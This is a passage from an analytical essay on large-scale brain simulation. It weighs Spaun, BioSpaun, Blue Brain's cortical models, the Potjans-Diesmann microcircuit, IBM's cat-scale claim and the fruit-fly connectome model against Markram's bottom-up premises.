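A model this elaborate could have been tuned to fit the data. Eliasmith replies that its parameters stay the same across all eight tasks, and that the rate at which its memory decays came from human experiments on other tasks. That is a good answer about parameters, but the designers also chose what each area computes, and they knew which tasks the model would face. The most persuasive evidence is therefore behaviour they didn't design for, such as the greater variability of longer counts.

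### What Spaun leaves out

Spaun cannot learn a completely new task. Its concepts hardly go beyond the digits 0 to 9, it can't move its eye, and the areas it includes have too few neurons. Eliasmith lists these limits himself and adds that the variability of Spaun's spikes doesn't always match that of real brains. A later version had 6.5 million neurons.

A deeper limit is that a least-squares procedure calculates Spaun's connection weights. A commenter on The Brains Blog objected that the model therefore has no biologically plausible mechanism for setting them. Eliasmith's group answers that a plausible learning rule could produce the same weights and that calculating them is faster. But only one of Spaun's eight tasks, gambling, changes any connection weights.

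*Passive nonlinear dendritic interactions as a general computational resource* (2019), which Eliasmith co-wrote, presents calculated weights as a way to build a mature, already trained system, and "in no way" as a theory of learning. The decoders in *A Spiking Neural Model of the Mental Lexicon* (2026) are also computed rather than learned from experience. So Spaun is a hypothesis about how an adult brain might do these tasks, and it explains little about how a brain acquires the ability to do them.

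### "It is not a brain model"

Markram dismissed Spaun for a different reason, telling Science News that it ignores important properties of neurons and so is unlikely to reveal anything about how the brain works. "It is not a brain model," he said. Christian Machens, a computational neuroscientist in Lisbon, said in the same article that Spaun, unlike other simulations, does something, which is also what distinguishes a brain from a plant. He called it a breakthrough in the sense that it captured what scientists know about the brain so far.

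Eliasmith, Gosmann and Choo (2016) quoted Markram's verdict at the start of their reply, *BioSpaun*, in which they replaced the point neurons in selected areas of Spaun with compartmental ones. Each new neuron was a simplified version of a traced cell with several hundred compartments. It had only 20 compartments and nine types of ion channel, but closely reproduced the traced cell's electrical behaviour.

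They first tested a small circuit that only had to pass a signal from 200 neurons to 50. The average error was 0.1 with point neurons in the receiving group and 0.21 with compartmental neurons, so the detail made the circuit noisier. They then substituted compartmental neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, the last stage of Spaun's visual system, and digit recognition accuracy stayed at 94%.

The new cells let the group simulate a drug. Tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, blocks sodium channels, so the group disabled a share of these channels in the model. Recognition accuracy barely declined with 50% of the channels blocked, but at 72% it had fallen to 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten digits.

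The other experiment was in a part of the frontal cortex that keeps track of which task Spaun is doing. Replacing the neurons there again made no visible difference. Blocking only about 20% of their sodium channels, however, made Spaun lose track of its task, with different effects on counting and recall. When counting, it often stopped partway and gave no answer within the two-second limit, especially on counts of five. When recalling a list, it started writing and then stopped, and its accuracy was at chance after the second item. The frontal area may be more fragile because it holds information by feeding its activity back into itself, which lets errors build up.

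Markram can cite these results to support his first premise, since Spaun's original neurons had no sodium channels to block. Eliasmith can answer that his group added this detail to two areas of a model that already worked, and that normal behaviour did not depend on it.

That last point is weaker than it sounds, because the framework fits its weights to whatever neurons the modeller supplies. If the new cells respond differently, the computer calculates new decoders to compensate. The group also strengthened synapses far from the cell body, by up to a factor of two, so that inputs would have roughly the same effect wherever they arrived. This removes much of the difference between a branching neuron and a point neuron. Performance was therefore preserved partly because of these adjustments. The result shows that detailed neurons can carry out Spaun's computations, but not that real dendrites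 contribute nothing more.

The drug results are a less circular test, since the group damaged the network without recalculating its weights to compensate. But they did not compare BioSpaun with animals given the drug. They also did not check whether point neurons that fired less readily would have failed in the same way, so the size of the advantage from realistic ion channels is unknown.

### Two guidelines for large models

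Eliasmith and Oliver Trujillo have proposed that modellers tie large brain models closely to behaviour and use methods that let them vary the level of detail. The two researchers object to projects that insist on one correct level of detail and expect interesting behaviour to emerge from it.

Much of what scientists know about the brain consists of measurements of what people and animals do, such as reaction times and error rates. Eliasmith (2014), in *How to build large, multi-scale, functional brain models*, argues that a model that produces no behaviour is hard to compare with these measurements.

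Eliasmith's position on detail is more flexible than Markram's criticism of Spaun implies. He told Joseph Carlsmith, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith* (2019), that the right level depends on the question, and that he adds complexity only when a simpler model fails. He had already found one possible case in his models of attention, which needed more neurons than seemed realistic and would need far fewer if dendrites could transform their inputs before passing them on. He thought this might double the computing required, which is still much less than simulating every channel in a branching cell would take.

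### IBM's cat-scale simulation

A model can use point neurons without a theory of function. In November 2009, a team at IBM led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation of about a billion point neurons and won the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing. The team said the simulation approached a cat's brain in its number of neurons and synapses, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009).

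Markram wrote a furious open letter to IBM's chief technology officer, calling the announcement a scam. His first reason, quoted in Futurismic's *IBM cat-brain sim actually a scam?* (2009), was that the simulated cells were point neurons "missing 99.999% of the brain", with no branches or detailed ion channels. He also said his own team could immediately load a similar network of points onto such a machine, but it would be a waste of time. According to Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM’s Cat Brain Simulation*, he thought the result fell short even of an ant's intelligence.

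Markram was right that a billion connected neurons are not a cat's brain, and that IBM's comparison encouraged people to think they were. But the simplicity of IBM's neurons doesn't establish this, since Spaun used equally simple neurons, four hundred times fewer of them, and could read digits and remember lists. Neither IBM's network nor Markram's own cortical columns had shown any cat-like ability. Seung compared the two projects in Scientific American, asking how anyone could know that Markram "isn't a scammer too".

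### The Potjans-Diesmann microcircuit

Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann had the narrower aim of finding out how the wiring of the cortex shapes its activity, so they kept the neurons as simple as possible. Their model, which appeared online in 2012 and in print in 2014, represents the tissue under one square millimetre of sensory cortex. It has 77,169 point neurons and about 300 million synapses, roughly 3,900 per cell. That is more than twice as many neurons as in Blue Brain's 2015 reconstruction, and about eight times as many synapses.

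The neurons sit in four layers, each with one excitatory and one inhibitory population. All of them obey the same equation with the same parameters. Inhibitory cells differ only in that their synapses lower the receiving cell's voltage, by more than excitatory synapses raise it. An eight-by-eight table gives the probability that a cell in one population connects to a cell in another, and a program draws the individual connections at random. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) notes that the two researchers compiled the model from about a dozen experimental studies.

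One doctoral student did most of the work on the model, which takes fewer than 400 lines of Python and runs on a laptop. In *Building on models*, Plesser, Davison and colleagues (2025) credit this simplicity and good documentation for the model's use by other researchers, which is rare in the field. By March 2024, 52 peer-reviewed studies had built on the model and 233 had cited it. Diesmann co-wrote the review, but the counts are public.

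Designers of brain-inspired chips adopted the model as a standard test, and in about five years went from running it 20 times slower than real time to running it 20 times faster than real time. One research group connected two copies of the model to study attention, and reproduced the different ways in which attending to a place and attending to a feature change the responses of visual neurons. Theorists have used it to check equations that describe whole populations of neurons at once, which would be hard to do with a model whose 31,000 cells all differ.

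Critics complain that the model performs no function and that some of its activity is wrong. Plesser and colleagues reply that its makers left out function on purpose, to complement the many models others had engineered for one task. They accept that its activity has too little of the slow fluctuation found in real cortex, and that it needs more than one type of inhibitory cell. Antonio Roque's group in Brazil found that replacing the identical neurons with several types, still without branches, changed the network's spontaneous activity considerably. So differences between cells matter here, but modellers can represent at least some of them without dendrites or a full set of ion channels.

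A later model produced the missing slow fluctuations by adding the rest of the visual cortex, while keeping the point neurons. It linked adapted versions of the microcircuit to represent all the visual areas in one hemisphere of a macaque's brain, and slow activity appeared once the connections between areas were strong enough. The modellers had to adjust the wiring slightly to get realistic firing rates, so this was not a pure prediction from the data.

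## Whether detail without theory explains anything

Markram's fourth premise claims both that function will emerge from correct parts and that researchers can then use the model to understand it. A simulation can succeed in several ways, not all of which support both claims. For example, a perfect copy of a brain would reproduce everything the original does but be just as hard to understand. A model reproduces a finding when its output matches an existing measurement that the modellers didn't use to build or adjust it. It makes a prediction when it gives a result nobody has measured, though this counts as evidence only once somebody does the experiment. An explanation identifies which features of the model cause a result, so that a researcher knows what would change the result and which features the model could do without.

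### What the 2015 simulation found

The best result in the 2015 reconstruction concerns calcium in the fluid around neurons, which makes synapses more likely to release neurotransmitter when a spike arrives. Experimenters usually keep brain slices in fluid with 2 millimoles of calcium per litre (2 mM), but measurements in living brains mostly run from 0.9 to 1.1 mM, rising to 1.2 or 1.3 mM as an animal falls asleep. Markram and colleagues simulated a slice of 139,834 neurons at different calcium levels. At 2 mM the neurons fired together in bursts about once a second, starting in layer 5 and spreading to other layers. At 1 mM the bursts disappeared and the cells fired irregularly, out of step with one another. The team then put real slices on an array of 60 electrodes, lowered the calcium, and saw the same change.

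This prediction succeeded, although the team tested it in its own laboratory. It also came with an explanation. Lowering calcium weakens excitatory synapses more than inhibitory ones. Going from 2 to 1.3 mM shifts the balance about 3.5-fold towards inhibition, which can stop a burst from spreading. Switching off groups of cells in the model supported this account. The network moved towards synchrony without basket cells, which inhibit other neurons at or near the cell body, and away from it without pyramidal cells.

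However, the explanation makes little use of the model's detail. The team took the synapses' sensitivity to calcium from experiments and entered it as three curves, one for each class of connection. They acknowledge that theorists had already shown in far simpler networks that the balance of excitation and inhibition determines a network's state. Frégnac (2021) similarly argues in *How Blue is the Sky?* that some of the parameters controlling how excitable the simulated tissue is come from simple empirical models of synaptic release rather than from the detailed circuit. A network of point neurons with the same three curves might have switched in the same way, but the 2015 paper did not include that comparison.

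Without readjusting the network, the team also tried to replicate experiments done on living animals. To imitate the flick of a whisker, they activated 60 fibres from the thalamus. As in real rats, most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds and inhibitory cells responded first, but fewer cells reduced their firing than in the animals. In another test, trios of layer 5 neurons fired in repeating sequences with precise delays, as experimenters had recorded in rats.

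These reproductions depended on the calcium level. The team ran the simulations at around 1.25 mM, near the switch between synchronous and irregular firing. At 1 mM, well within the range for waking animals, the repeating sequences vanished. Markram's team took this as a prediction that living cortex operates close to the switch. A sceptic could reply that calcium was a free parameter, which the team set once for all the tests at the value that worked. Frégnac also doubts that such matches validate the model, because sparse firing and travelling waves appear in large simulations whether their neurons are detailed or simple.

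The model did not produce UP and DOWN states, the alternation between active periods and near silence that can occur in living cortex. The team suggested that these states may need the thalamus, other cortical areas or chemicals the model lacked. *Hoopla over a bit of rat brain…a complete brain simulation?* (Bownds, 2015) called the whole exercise a waste of money because real neurons constantly grow and withdraw synapses, while the model's wiring was fixed. Fixed wiring matters little for a burst that lasts a fraction of a second, but many of the functions Markram hoped would emerge depend on learning.

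Telling two stimuli apart was the closest the simulation came to performing a function. Some layer 5 cells responded differently to inputs 150 micrometres apart, and a few could separate inputs only 50 micrometres apart. The team also found that the calcium level at which the switch occurred stopped changing once the simulated circuit was about as large as their microcircuit, and concluded that this was the smallest unit the cortex needs for processing information. That conclusion goes well beyond the result, because a network can have stable activity at a given size without processing anything useful.

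### Testing one detail at a time

In Scientific American's *Supercomputer Simulates Rat Brain Fragment* (2015), Eliasmith said that "the complexity of the model far outstrips the simplicity of what is being captured." Markram replied that the model was a first, imperfect draft that would improve as experimenters supplied more details. This is a fair answer to complaints about missing glia or plasticity, but it doesn't answer Eliasmith, who was objecting that the results didn't justify the detail already in the model. Adding more detail makes the model more complex and may leave the findings just as simple.

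Koch and Buice (2015), both at the Allen Institute for Brain Science, proposed a way to decide which details matter. They adapted Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers. In the biological version, a trained observer tries to tell recordings of real tissue from those of a simulation given the same input. Under their proposal, a modeller would add a mechanism only if the observer could detect its effect on a chosen set of measurements.

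Koch and Buice's main example is the ion channel. The current through a patch of membrane comes from thousands of proteins that open and close at random, but Blue Brain's neurons mostly used Hodgkin and Huxley's smooth equations for the total current. If an observer who sees only firing rates can't distinguish the equations from the individual channels, then those channels are irrelevant to explaining the rates, even though they cause every spike. In passages that Bownds quotes, Koch and Buice also ask whether a modeller could remove the active ion channels from the dendrites of the large layer 5 pyramidal cells without anyone noticing. They found no rigorous argument in the 2015 papers for stopping at one level of detail rather than another.

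A modeller can test whether a biological detail matters by building two versions of a network, one with the detail and one without, and comparing them. Eliasmith's group did something close to this when it put compartmental neurons into Spaun and found that digit recognition was no better or worse.

But the result of Koch and Buice's test depends on what the observer measures. Frégnac points out that different mixtures of excitation and inhibition can produce identical spikes. Some inhibition works by opening channels that let incoming current leak away without changing the cell's voltage. To an observer counting spikes, a neuron silenced this way looks the same as a resting one, though it will respond very differently to the next input. The observer must therefore also measure conductances, or at least test how the cell responds. For a study of epilepsy drugs, the measurements would have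 to include the response to the drug, and ion channels would easily qualify for inclusion in the model. The test therefore gives no single correct level of detail, and modellers who use it must say what they want to find out. Koch and Buice compared brain simulation with weather forecasting, which improved enormously after 1950 and had a definite question to answer, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. They thought Blue Brain had built an impressive scaffold for asking definite questions about brains.

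### A model 140 times larger

Blue Brain's successor to the 2015 model covers eight areas of the rat's somatosensory cortex, but not the part that serves the whiskers. In *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II, Physiology and experimentation)*, in *eLife*, Isbister and colleagues describe 4.2 million compartmental neurons joined by 13.2 billion synapses. The team recreated five laboratory experiments, using two to calibrate the model and three to test and extend it.

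Without outside input, the network was silent. The team estimated that about two synapses were missing for every one in the model, because their axons come from other parts of the brain. In the seven-column block used in most of the simulations, seven were missing for every one. To replace this input, they injected a randomly fluctuating conductance into every cell body. Its average strength had to differ between nine populations (the excitatory and inhibitory cells of the various layers), and a tenth setting controlled how noisy it was. Isbister and colleagues count these ten settings as the model's only free parameters at the network level, because they had fixed the cells and synapses beforehand and did not readjust them to get the right network activity.

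An algorithm tuned the input until each population fired at a chosen fraction of its recorded rate. Electrodes tend to pick up the most active neurons, which makes recorded averages too high by an unknown amount, so the team tried fractions from 10% to 100%, along with several levels of calcium and noise. They then simulated whisker flicks of different strengths, and 21 of 72 combinations gave responses with roughly realistic timing. From these they chose one, with firing at 30% of recorded rates and calcium at 1.05 mM, for the three remaining experiments.

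The team had fitted the average firing rates, so they did not emerge from the parts. Still, ten parameters is very few for a network of this size, and they were not arbitrary, since populations missing more synapses needed more injected input. The timing of the whisker responses is better evidence of emergence. Inhibitory cells in most layers responded before excitatory ones, as in real animals, and the team had not fitted the model to produce that order. The calcium level was also within the range measured in waking animals, unlike in the 2015 team's comparisons.

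In their abstract, Isbister and colleagues describe the five experiments as reproduced "under a single parameterization". One reviewer, whose report *eLife* published with the paper, objected that the results did not entirely show this, because the team changed the overall level of stimulation and the outcome depended on it. The team replied that these settings reflect real uncertainty about calcium, outside input and recording bias, and that other researchers had independently put the true firing rates at 10% to 30% of the recorded ones. Both have a point, since the last three experiments did share one setting, but the whisker experiments had helped to select it. The setting also did not carry over to the full model, because when the team simulated all eight areas at 30%, the whole network went into synchronized bursts resembling epilepsy, and they had to reduce the target to 25% or less.

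Isbister and colleagues borrowed many of their measurements, applying mouse data to rats, adult data to young animals, and data from the hindlimb and whisker areas to the whole region. They tested the model mainly against whisker responses, although it excludes the whisker area, and compared it with one study of the visual cortex. They said they knew of no equivalent recordings from the areas they had modelled, and that all 19 comparable rodent models in a recent review also mix sources. Agreement with whisker data suggests the model has captured something common to sensory cortex, but it can't show that the parameters are right for the areas in the model. A mismatch could come from the borrowed data as easily as from a wrong rule.

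The three later experiments show what a detailed model can add. One simulated an earlier experiment in mice, in which using light to silence excitatory cells in layer 4 made cells in layers 2 and 3 respond less to whisker stimulation. The simulation reproduced this drop. The team then cut only the model's direct connections from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3, which nobody can do in an animal, and the response fell by almost the same amount. So in the model, the effect comes from direct excitation rather than an indirect route through inhibitory cells. This explains how the model behaves and predicts that the same mechanism operates in mice. The simulation also suggested that layer 5 contributes much less than layer 4, which experimenters may soon be able to check.

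The other two matched less closely. When the team stimulated one class of inhibitory cell, excitatory cells responded less to contrast, as in the visual cortex of mice. But another inhibitory class, whose cells respond to contrast in mice, showed no reliable response in the model. The last experiment tested how well inhibitory cells pick up signals from excitatory ones. In a brain slice, stimulating ten excitatory cells was enough to send a readable signal. In the model, which was set to imitate a living brain, ten was far too few, but 1,000 produced a clear response. The team had expected this because synapses are less reliable at lower calcium, but the result is a new prediction rather than a reproduction.

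*eLife*'s editors found the results solid but noted that the team could probably have obtained them with "a much smaller portion of the model". Only one of the main figures showed simulations of the full region. Simulating the spread of activity between areas did require the full region. A stimulus in the forelimb area set off a delayed response in another area, but only in layer 6. The team told the reviewers that they knew of no data confirming this.

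The reviewer who questioned the single setting also complained, in the reports on Isbister and colleagues' paper, that the simulated cortex never did or perceived anything an animal would, and asked what anyone had learned from it conceptually. The team replied that they would have liked to go further, but that their main goal was to publish a well-tested model that others could use, which they called a stepping stone towards studying perception and task performance. Studies of brain waves, plasticity and the spread of activity have already used the model, and the reviewer eventually agreed that it was a useful resource, but noted that most of the limitations remained. A shared resource is worthwhile, but it is much less than Markram's fourth premise requires, since nobody has reported a cognitive function emerging from one of Blue Brain's circuits.

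### Working copies and explanations

Even if function did emerge from a detailed brain model, researchers might still not understand how the model works. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes a similar problem with the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a near-identical version, Atari's game console. Engineers photographed the chip, traced all 3,510 of its transistors and their connections, and simulated the voltage on every wire. The simulation runs the original video games and produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Two researchers applied the standard methods of neuroscience to these data. For instance, they removed transistors one at a time and found some that only one game, such as Donkey Kong, needed. Each of these transistors does a simple job that a particular game happens to depend on, so it would be a mistake to call them the transistors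 for that game. The methods turned up many patterns but did not reveal how the processor works.

The chip supports the first half of Markram's premise, because correct parts with correct wiring produced working behaviour, but it counts against the second half, because complete access to every part did not lead to understanding. Even the support for the first half is limited, because the chip plays games only when somebody loads one. A reconstructed cortex without learning or a lifetime of experience may likewise lack the equivalent of a program.

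Matteo Carandini, a neuroscientist at University College London, argued in *From circuits to behavior* (2012) that the gap between circuits and behaviour is too wide to cross directly, so researchers should first work out which computations groups of neurons perform. One example is normalization, in which a neuron's response is divided by the summed activity of its neighbours. Different parts of the brain seem to use different circuits for this operation. If so, researchers won't discover it from a list of ion channels and other subcellular details, and two models with different details could account for it equally well.

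Machens, who had praised Spaun, objects that one must understand how something works before one can build it. This is too strong as a general rule. Blue Brain recounted the neurons in rat cortex because it was trying to build something nobody understood, and a failed attempt can show what is not yet known. The objection is stronger when a model runs but does nothing in particular, because such a model lacks the criterion of success that Seung asked for.

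Frégnac adds that Blue Brain's simulations had no connection to behaviour, perception or illusions. Illusions would be a useful test, because a model that made the same perceptual mistakes as an animal would be hard to dismiss, but an isolated piece of cortex can't make such mistakes.

Einevoll and colleagues reply that critics have confused the simulator with the models that run on it. Newton needed calculus to work out what orbits his law of gravity implied, so that he could compare them with those of the planets. Calculus was not a theory of gravity, and it would have worked equally well for a rival law. Similarly, a brain simulator calculates what any proposed network would do, including the brain waves and scans it would produce, which a theorist can compare with real ones. This is a good defence of the software, which theory-driven modellers can also use. But because Newton already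 had a law to test, the analogy gives weaker support to building a very detailed model before anyone has a theory.

### Wiring, computing power and recordings

Some of the best recent evidence for bottom-up modelling comes from a model whose neurons have almost no biological detail. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated the brain of an adult fruit fly with more than 125,000 point neurons. The wiring, with some 50 million synapses, came from an electron microscope map of a real fly's brain. All the neurons had the same electrical properties, and the main free parameter was the strength of a single synapse. When the team activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the network to the motor neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube. The team used the simulation to predict which cells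 along the way would trigger feeding, and confirmed many of these predictions by activating the cells with light in living flies.

The fly model reproduces, predicts and explains behavior, at least for simple reflexes. Researchers can silence its neurons one at a time and trace the path from taste to movement. It supports Markram's view that function can come from measured structure without a prior theory of what each part computes, and Seung's view that wiring matters more than elaborate cell models. It doesn't prove that dendrites are unimportant in mammals, whose cortical neurons are larger and depend far more on learning. The fly model also had an advantage over every Blue Brain circuit because it ran from the senses to the muscles. It leaves out hunger and other internal states, which can change how a real fly responds to the same taste.

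The faster computers that Markram counted on have arrived before the measurements that detailed models need. In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. It has about nine million compartmental neurons and 26 billion synapses, roughly twice as many of each as the *eLife* model. But nobody has mapped every connection in a mouse cortex, so the team had to estimate much of the wiring, and the result mainly shows that a computer can run a model of this size.

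In 2026, researchers at Stanford proposed getting around the missing measurements by training a brain model on recordings of neural activity. Training would set the parameters that Markram's team took from individual cells and general rules. Such a model could predict very well, and might pass Koch and Buice's imitation game without containing any realistic ion channels. But its internal parts need not correspond to anything in the brain, so explaining why it works could be as hard as explaining the chip. It would also be less reliable at predicting the effects of a drug or mutation unlike anything in its training data, where a model with the right channels ought to do better.
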